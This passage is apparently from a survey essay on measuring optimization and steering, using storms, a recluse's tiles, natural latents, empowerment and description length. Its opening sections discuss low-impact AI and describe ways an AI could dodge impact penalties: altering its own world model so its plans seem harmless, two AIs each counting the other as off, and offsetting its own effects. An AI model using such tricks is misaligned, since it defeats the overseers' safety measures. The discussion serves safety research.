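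*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) separates the choice of a comparison world, or baseline, from the choice of an impact measure and the accuracy of the AI's world model. Cancellation depends heavily on the baseline. If the AI compares the present with the world when it was switched on, it has a reason to undo changes that other people make. If it compares the present with a world in which it never acted, it has a reason to reverse its own past actions, even after people have come to rely on them. Comparing each new action with doing nothing from now on avoids both problems, but it fails for a self-driving car about to enter a bend, because the car will crash if it does nothing.

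Some cancelling is desirable, as when a robot opens a door on its way to fetch groceries and then closes it again. Naiff and Goel therefore see some merit in a baseline that covers a limited period, so that the AI reverses short-lived side effects but leaves old ones alone.

They also doubt that recording only large objects would produce the right cells. In an example they take from Armstrong, an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which measurably changes the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison. Ignoring unpredictable effects doesn't help, because the AI can estimate the change in the orbits.

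Naiff and Goel suggest one possible measure, which takes the largest gap in any feature between the actual world and the baseline and averages it over the AI's uncertainty. They say that only predictable impact should count, but this formula estimates the difference between worlds directly, so it can penalize a wing flap for effects the AI can't predict. The measure also depends on units. GDP in dollars will produce far larger gaps than air pressure in bars, so the AI could ignore air pressure.

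Other proposals don't need a list of measurements. Relative reachability penalizes an AI for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been. But it averages over all states with equal weight, which is the counting measure again. If an action makes one of four states permanently unreachable and doesn't delay reaching the others, the penalty can be as high as 1/4. If somebody lists the lost state as nine separate states, the penalty for the same action can be 9/12, or 3/4.

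Naiff and Goel point out that an AI also has an incentive to lower its penalty by altering its world model until its plans seem to have little impact, since R depends on the AI's own predictions. They found little research on this problem in the context of low impact, and consider it as important as the choice of baseline or measure.

### Two influences that hide each other

Suppose two machines stand on the coast, and either one alone would divert every storm to the uninhabited district. Each machine has an impact of zero when compared with a world that lacks only that machine, because the other would still divert every storm. Removing both, however, shifts the probabilities by 3/4. Arbital describes the same problem with two AIs, each ready to do the other's work, and credits Armstrong with noticing it first.

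Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar gap in a scheme where two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for the Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one, and each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI counts its own answer as having almost no impact, but together they deflect the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is on. A comment under Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017) adds that asking for the "correct" coordinate is safe with a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, but may be dangerous if the AI has to work out the physics itself, because it could find an unintended way to influence the world.

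The paperclip factory has the same structure inside a single agent. Its heat raises the town's chance of a storm by ten percentage points, and its weather system lowers that chance by ten. The chance of a storm is therefore the same as in a world without the AI, as it would be if the AI had never done anything. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power would also give the AI no more bits for the town's weather, on average, than chance would. But the chance of a storm differs by ten percentage points from a world in which the factory runs with the weather system off. Someone who has only the storm record can discover this difference by switching off the weather system for enough seasons.

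## Is there a correct partition?

So far, whoever took the measurement has also chosen the partition, and different choices have often given different results. The four main proposals for a less arbitrary partition are to base its cells on somebody's preferences, how the world evolves, what an observer can sense and do, or how briefly one can describe a state.

We can test each proposal on four invented cases:

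- A butterfly flaps at random and changes which of four districts the next storm strikes. The butterfly should get no credit.
- A forecaster with an excellent model waves a paper fan just as gently, at a moment chosen so that the storm strikes the uninhabited district. This should count as steering.
- A recluse has 1,000 tiles on her garden wall, each black on one side and white on the other. Every night the wind turns each tile at random, and every day she restores an irregular pattern that nobody else cares about. This should also count.
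- Somebody adds 100 coin flips to the record. They don't affect the storm or the tiles, so no score should change.

### Sets of equally good outcomes

If preferences determine the partition, two outcomes share a cell when they are equally good. Splitting such a cell doesn't change Yudkowsky's score with default probabilities or Garrabrant's measure. The cells can be enormous. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* gives the example of a rocket that brings samples home from another planet. Almost every state in which the samples aren't safely on Earth is equally bad, so two cells are nearly enough.

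*Measuring Optimization Power* gives a physical reason for starting from preferences. Suppose a switch decides whether the world is saved, and nobody knows whether it is set to 0 or 1. Somebody forces it to 1. By the second law of thermodynamics, the bit of uncertainty about the switch must move elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. The person cares about the switch and not at all about the photon, so the world has improved by their ranking. Yudkowsky concludes that if our preferences didn't separate the variables we care about from everything else, the second law would make optimization impossible.

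A small model shows how much indifference this takes. The switch starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and no photon is present. A reversible rule sets the switch to 1 and emits a photon only if the switch was already at 1. The presence or absence of the photon records the old setting, so there are two possible states both before and after. If a state gets one point for having the switch at 1 and loses w points for having a photon, the rule changes the average score from 0.5 to 1 − w/2. The gain is half a point when w is 0 and disappears when w is 1. No reversible rule can improve the average when w is 1, because the two starting states must lead to different final states and only one state scores a full point.

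So the person can care a little about the photon, as long as they care more about the switch. They also need the photon to be able to take on the uncertainty about the switch. If a photon were equally likely to be present or absent at the start, all four combinations of switch and photon would be equally likely, and a reversible rule could only rearrange them, which would leave the switch as uncertain as before.

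Partitioning outcomes by the townspeople's preferences works well for the storm. The chosen wave of the fan scores 2 bits, the random flap does no better than chance over many storms, and the added coin flips don't affect the measurement because nobody minds how they land. But the townspeople are indifferent between all the patterns on the wall, so the recluse scores 0 bits by their partition and 1,000 bits a day by her own ranking, which puts her pattern first.

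Sometimes there is nobody to ask which states are better. *Order-theoretic optimization* points out that a ball rolling downhill moves up an ordering of states without experiencing any state as better than another. Even when there is somebody to ask, their ranking of states doesn't determine when to measure them. For example, the recluse's wall is perfect at dusk but random at dawn. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* notes that the observer has to either choose a date or judge the whole history by its best, worst or middle state. Judging by the best state favours a system that succeeds once, while judging by the worst favours one that keeps things from getting bad.

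### Working out what somebody wants

An observer who doesn't know the preferences has to infer them from results, and the finest partition makes this too easy. For any result, there is a preference ordering that ranks it first, so even the exact sequence of thirty coin flips can be treated as the preferred outcome.

Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* compares this to a puzzle about probability. A fair coin is as likely to produce twenty heads as any other sequence of twenty flips, yet twenty heads makes people suspect the coin. Suppose one coin in 10,000 always lands heads and the rest are fair. A fair coin has a one in 1,048,576 chance of producing twenty heads, so after seeing them, the odds are about 105 to 1 that the coin always lands heads.

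Now suppose the string looks random, and one coin in 10,000 is fixed to produce a particular string, with all 1,048,576 strings equally likely. A coin fixed to produce this string is certain to produce it, but only one fixed coin in 1,048,576 is fixed to this string. A fixed coin is therefore no more likely than a fair one to produce it, and the chance that the coin is fixed stays at one in 10,000. Similarly, an ordering that somebody invents to fit one result should start with a tiny probability.

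Yudkowsky requires a supposed preference to make events easier to predict. In effect, the claim that someone has the preference must shorten the description of events by more bits than it takes to state the claim. For one day, describing the recluse's goal takes 1,000 bits and saves 1,000 bits, so there is no gain. Over ten days, listing the patterns takes 10,000 bits while describing the goal still takes 1,000, so the claim that she wants this pattern saves almost 9,000 bits.

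But "the wall always shows this pattern by dusk" is just as short and doesn't mention wanting anything. *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore adds a second condition, that there is no better description that leaves out optimization. Describing a system in terms of optimization is useful when we can disturb it in ways that make its next steps hard to predict but leave its final result predictable. If visitors hide the recluse's ladder, we may not know whether she will borrow another or stack some boxes, but we can still expect the pattern to return. Yudkowsky accepts that this depends on what the observer knows, since a mind that could calculate everything in her brain wouldn't need to mention her goals.

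Vanessa Kosoy has a related measure that compares a system with programs drawn at random from a universal prior, which makes shorter programs more likely. The score is minus the logarithm of the chance that such a program would do at least as well as the system. To compare systems with different goals, Kosoy recommends subtracting the length of each goal's description from the score. Suppose two programs work in the same way, but one contains a goal of 10 bits and the other a goal of 500 bits. If only programs that contain the same goal can match them, the second scores roughly 490 bits more before this correction, because random programs are much less likely to contain the longer goal.

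Penalizing longer explanations helps with coincidences, but it doesn't reliably identify what somebody wants. Suppose a chess player wants to win and sometimes blunders. An explanation that gives her this goal also has to describe her blunders. A shorter explanation is that she wanted to make exactly the moves she made and chose perfectly. Another, about as short, is that she wanted to avoid exactly those moves and always chose the worst option. All of these explanations fit the game, but they rank its outcomes in completely different ways. To choose between them, the observer has to assume something about how people pursue their goals.

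### Variables that predict their own future

A partition based on dynamics doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. It keeps the variables that predict their own future and drops the rest. The simplest setting is a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on the current state and chance. A partition of its states is called lumpable if, for any two cells A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving into B.

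Suppose a town's weather has three states, and the table gives the chance of each state tomorrow.

| Today | Dry tomorrow | Drizzle tomorrow | Downpour tomorrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Drizzle | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Downpour | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

We can merge drizzle and downpour into "wet", because the chance of a dry day tomorrow is 0.5 after either. The result is a Markov chain with two states. We can't merge dry and drizzle into "no downpour" and still have a Markov chain, because the chance of a downpour tomorrow is 0.1 after a dry day and 0.2 after drizzle. In the merged record, that chance depends on earlier days as well as today. It is 11.7% if yesterday had a downpour and today does not, but 13.5% after a long spell without one.

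If the division into wet and dry days is lumpable, somebody can steer today's weather from downpour to drizzle, then leave it alone, without changing the chances of any later entries in the record. Today is still recorded as wet, so the record doesn't show the change either.

Many systems have several lumpable partitions. The finest partition and the partition with a single cell always qualify. If somebody tosses 100 coins every day, partitioning by the weather alone is lumpable, and so is partitioning by the coins alone. If the coins instead stay where they first landed, each coin's state perfectly predicts its future state, so a rule that keeps every variable with this property would keep all 100 coins. *Quantum Coarse-Graining, Symmetries and Reducibility of Dynamics* (Kabernik, 2018) gives a general condition for reducing the dynamics of random and quantum systems. The condition can involve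 a broader class of symmetries than Noether's theorem, which connects symmetries with conserved quantities. But it doesn't determine which of several working reductions an observer should use.

### Is a coarse description subjective?

Physicists have long disputed whether coarse-graining describes the world or only our view of it. The philosopher Michael Redhead called it "one of the most deceitful artifices" he had met in theoretical physics. A drop of ink in a glass of water, for example, spreads into ever thinner threads. The ink's volume stays the same, as volumes of exact states do under Liouville's theorem, but the whole glass looks pale blue. The coarse description changes in only one direction, although the exact laws work equally well backwards.

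Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, responds to the charges that the one-way behaviour is an illusion and that it depends on a human choice of cells. She thinks both charges come from a bad defence of coarse-graining, which says that we may ignore fine details because our instruments can't detect them. She argues that this limit on our instruments isn't sufficient to justify coarse-graining, because we can't always predict the future values of observable variables from their current ones. It isn't necessary either, since physicists don't check the resolution of their instruments when they derive equations for one-way behaviour, and better microscopes are unlikely to change which details they drop.

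Her own defence is that some coarse variables follow laws that don't explicitly refer to the details left out. She calls this autonomy. Leaving out details isn't enough to produce it. For example, one could summarize the positions of everyone in Cambridge by their centre of mass, but predicting where it will go next would require knowing where each person is going.

Robertson also explains that a coarse law is reliable if coarse-graining after every small step gives the same result as calculating the exact future and coarse-graining only at the end. In the doubling map, where each step uncovers the next binary digit of the starting point, coarse-graining after each step always gives the left half a probability of one in two. The exact calculation gives the same probability if the digits are random, but it gives a probability of one for ten steps in a row if a planner has set the next ten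 digits to 0.

The spin echo fails in the same way, since the order hidden in the nuclei determines the later signal. Robertson doesn't consider it a counterexample, because the method should work only when the discarded details don't affect what happens later. She says this is so often the case because nature is kind.

That is a good answer to the objection that coarse-graining is merely subjective, but a measure of steering has to work when somebody has arranged the details. A coarse law derived for an undisturbed atmosphere would leave out both the butterfly's flap and the forecaster's fan as irrelevant. The law can still be useful as a default. If a planner makes the state visit the left half ten times in a row, the record departs from the law's prediction by 10 bits.

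Physicists also coarse-grain for reasons other than autonomy. *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020) notes that they use the technique to turn theories of individual self-moving particles, such as swimming bacteria, into theories of populations. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021) criticizes philosophers for discussing coarse-graining almost entirely in connection with irreversibility. A biologist who wants to know where bacteria gather may need different variables from someone studying how ink spreads.

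### Information that survives at a distance

John Wentworth, an AI researcher who studies how different minds form concepts, argues that chaos explains why such variables exist. On a frictionless billiard table, the balls' paths soon become unpredictable, as the pinball's did. But their total energy doesn't change, so a forecast of it remains as accurate as the first measurement. The energy, the number of balls and the size of the table are nearly all of our initial information that still helps us make predictions far into the future.

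*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns a related idea into a theorem. Two observers make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. The two parts must be independent once we know either observer's variable, a condition called mediation. A variable satisfies a second condition, redundancy, if we can work it out from either part alone. A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent over distant regions, because each region shows the same temperature and the regions' detailed motions are nearly independent once we know it.

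By the theorem, if one observer's variable is a natural latent, anyone who knows the other observer's variable can work it out. Any variable that satisfies mediation must include all the information the two parts share, and a redundant variable is part of that shared information. A variable without redundancy can't always be worked out this way, because the other observer could use X₁ or X₂ itself as their variable.

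The result also holds approximately. In one of the paper's examples, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats the experiment. The majority side is usually the same both times. Seeing the second batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

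This seems to be the best available argument that some partitions are more than a matter of taste, but a natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose the two halves of a box have the same temperature, either hot or cold, and each half contains a fair coin. The two coins match 90% of the time. Temperature alone leaves 0.53 bits of shared information between the coins unexplained. If we add the first coin to the variable, observing the second half of the box still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the variable. Neither variable is close to meeting both conditions.

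The theorem also assumes that the observers agree on how to divide the world into parts. If we add 100 independent coin flips to one part, they don't enter the natural latent, but they do if somebody copies them into both parts. Copying can therefore make useless information natural. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, a published conversation with Wentworth, Soto (2024) uses the example of pressure to raise the related question of whether natural abstractions depend on one's goals.

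The recluse's tiles show that the choice can also depend on whether the system being measured is present. Without her, the wind turns every tile at random, so the pattern at dusk gives no information about the next day's, but when she is there it predicts the next day's perfectly. The pattern is then a natural latent over the two days for an observer who doesn't know it beforehand. A partition based on the default world leaves out the tiles, and so fails to measure her work, while one based on the actual world includes them. People often preserve details that chaos would otherwise erase, so an observer who wants to find steering should compare both worlds before dropping a variable.

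### What an observer can sense and do

Another way to choose the cells is to ask what a particular observer can distinguish. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv used this idea in 2005 to define empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what its own sensors will later detect. In symbols,

empowerment = max I(A; S)

where A is the agent's action, S is its later sensor reading, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions at random. If a robot can move reliably to any of eight places and its sensor identifies each one, its empowerment is 3 bits. If the sensor reports only "left" or "right" and both are reachable, it is 1 bit. States that give the same reading share a cell.

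Empowerment describes what an agent could do, not what it has done. The robot keeps its 3 bits even if it never moves, so empowerment can't replace a measure of steering. It does explain why the same push can be an accident or a choice. Suppose there are four ways to wave a fan, and each would send the next storm to a different district. A forecaster who knows which wave leads where has 2 bits of empowerment over the storm. Someone who thinks every wave leaves each district with a one-in-four chance has zero bits.

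Steering is not entirely relative to the observer, because chaos limits everyone's predictions, as AI Impacts argues. Beyond such a limit, nobody can choose how to wave the fan based on the storm it will cause.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes similarly argued that entropy depends on the variables an experimenter chooses to observe and control, and not only on the physical system. Suppose a wall in a box separates two kinds of argon that nobody can tell apart. Removing the wall seems to change nothing, so a chemist would say that the entropy stays the same. Somebody later invents a membrane that lets only one kind through. With one mole of gas at 300 kelvin, that person could use the mixing to obtain up to about 1,700 joules of work, and would say that the entropy rises if the gases mix without doing that work. Each description is right for the experiments that person can carry out.

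The usual objection is that physical facts shouldn't depend on what anyone knows. Becoming less certain about the molecules in ice doesn't melt it. *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry* (Robertson and Franklin, 2024) describes the same tension. If we knew the exact position and momentum of every particle, the probabilities in statistical mechanics would seem to disappear, yet they accurately describe systems as different as steam engines and stars.

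In *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C discusses this question using Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a small door. The demon has to store a record of what it did, so the free space in its memory limits how much more it can sort. Daniel C finds it implausible that this capacity changes when a spectator changes their mind about the memory's contents. But a spectator who learns the contents has a physical record of them, which could be used to help clear the demon's memory. This makes the demon and spectator together more capable, without changing what the demon can do alone. Likewise, the extra work from the argon comes from a real membrane, not from someone's opinion.

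A simpler weakness of partitions by observation is that they give extra weight to whatever is close to the agent's sensors. If we connect 100 lamps to the robot's controls and let it see them, its empowerment rises by 100 bits, even if the lamps do nothing else. The tiles also raise empowerment for anyone who can see and turn them, but the 100 coin flips don't, because nobody can choose how they land.

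The observer's abilities also affect what seems impressive. *Measuring Optimization Power* notes that a solution obvious to a person can be very hard for a chimpanzee or a snail to find. People tend to take their own competence as the default, so an obvious solution doesn't seem improbable to them. Yudkowsky used this in 2008 to explain why many people said AI had made no progress. In his view, they gave machines no credit for anything a person could do without effort.

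### The shortest description

A partition might be unnecessary if we could tell from a state alone whether it had been optimized. Altair suggests that we can, because optimized states tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can generate them. *Draft: Detecting optimization* argues that this measure could reveal patterns people would miss, such as coin flips that spell out the binary digits of π.

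A result that ranks high in a simple ordering has a short description. Suppose an ordering of the 2<sup>1000</sup> patterns on the wall takes c bits to describe. A result worth b bits under equal weights is in the best 1/2<sup>b</sup> of the patterns, so we can identify it by describing the ordering and giving its place in the ranking. This takes about c + 1,000 − b bits. If the ordering takes 50 bits and the result is worth 900, the total is about 150 bits, whereas almost every random pattern needs about 1,000. Altair adds that if an optimizer is part of the system, any ordering stored inside it must be much smaller than the state of the whole system. On this view, real optimizers should usually have orderings that are short to describe.

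Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, also argue that the best and worst solutions to a problem are more likely to be simple, though only under certain circumstances. The restriction matters because if we chose an ordering at random, its best pattern would almost certainly look random too, since fewer than one pattern in 1,024 has a description more than ten bits shorter than the pattern itself.

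The recluse's ordering, for example, takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and her result counts as 1,000 bits of optimization, so the description of the wall doesn't get shorter. We can detect her work this way only if we include more of her surroundings. If she keeps a drawing of the pattern indoors, the wall and the drawing together take about 2,000 bits to describe in the morning, when they differ, and about 1,000 at dusk, when they match.

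The method also finds optimization where most people would see none. A pond has a shorter description after it freezes, and so does a library after a vandal replaces every page with a blank one, even if the vandal was trying to do something else. If a program resets 100 dummy variables to zero, the complexity falls by about 100 bits. The added coin flips are harmless only because they are as complex at the end as at the beginning.

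The choice of programming language can easily change an outcome's complexity by more than the 2 bits needed to name one of four districts, so for small outcomes it can matter more than the steering. A single storm in the uninhabited district is also no simpler than one anywhere else, so this method can't distinguish the forecaster from the butterfly. It could with a thousand storms, because a thousand storms in the same district are simpler to describe than a thousand scattered across all four.

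A further problem with exact states is that the complexity of a whole closed system barely changes if it follows a simple, reversible law, however skilfully one part steers the rest. We can calculate the later state from the earlier one and the number of steps, and vice versa. Specifying even a billion steps takes only about 30 bits. Any large fall in complexity therefore has to occur in one part of the system, or in a coarse description of it.

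Daniel C proposes Kolmogorov complexity as an objective measure of entropy, arguing that realistic computers would give similar program lengths. But the proposal first divides the physical states into cells that behave approximately like a Markov chain, then measures the complexity of each cell's label. Daniel C also separates the agent, the part of the world it optimizes and everything else. The agent can lower the entropy of the part it optimizes by releasing waste heat, storing a record in its own memory, or using information it already has about that part. This explains clearly where the disorder goes, but someone still has to choose the cells and the agent's boundary before calculating a length.

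### How the proposals differ

| Case | Preferences | Dynamics | Observer | Description length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random flap | Cancels on average | Drops out of long-run records | No control without a forecast | No shorter description |
| Chosen wave of the fan | Counts | Also drops out | Counts if the forecast works | Too small to detect |
| Recluse's tiles | Count by her ranking only | Count only if the system includes her | Count for anyone who can see and turn them | Count only with a copy of the pattern |
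| 100 added coin flips | No effect | May get cells of their own | No effect unless someone can set them | No effect unless something resets them |

Preferences come closest to passing all the tests, if we know whose preferences to use. The recluse's ranking shows her steering, the townspeople's ranking shows the forecaster's steering, and we have no reason to expect one partition to work for both. The other proposals are more useful for questions we can't answer using preferences, such as whether the forecaster could have known where the storm would go.

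A partition based on preferences can also have cells that nobody could aim at. Suppose a man wants the next storm to contain an even number of raindrops. His partition has only two cells and matches his preferences, but one drop more or less changes which cell the outcome falls in. To steer the result, he would have to control or count every drop.
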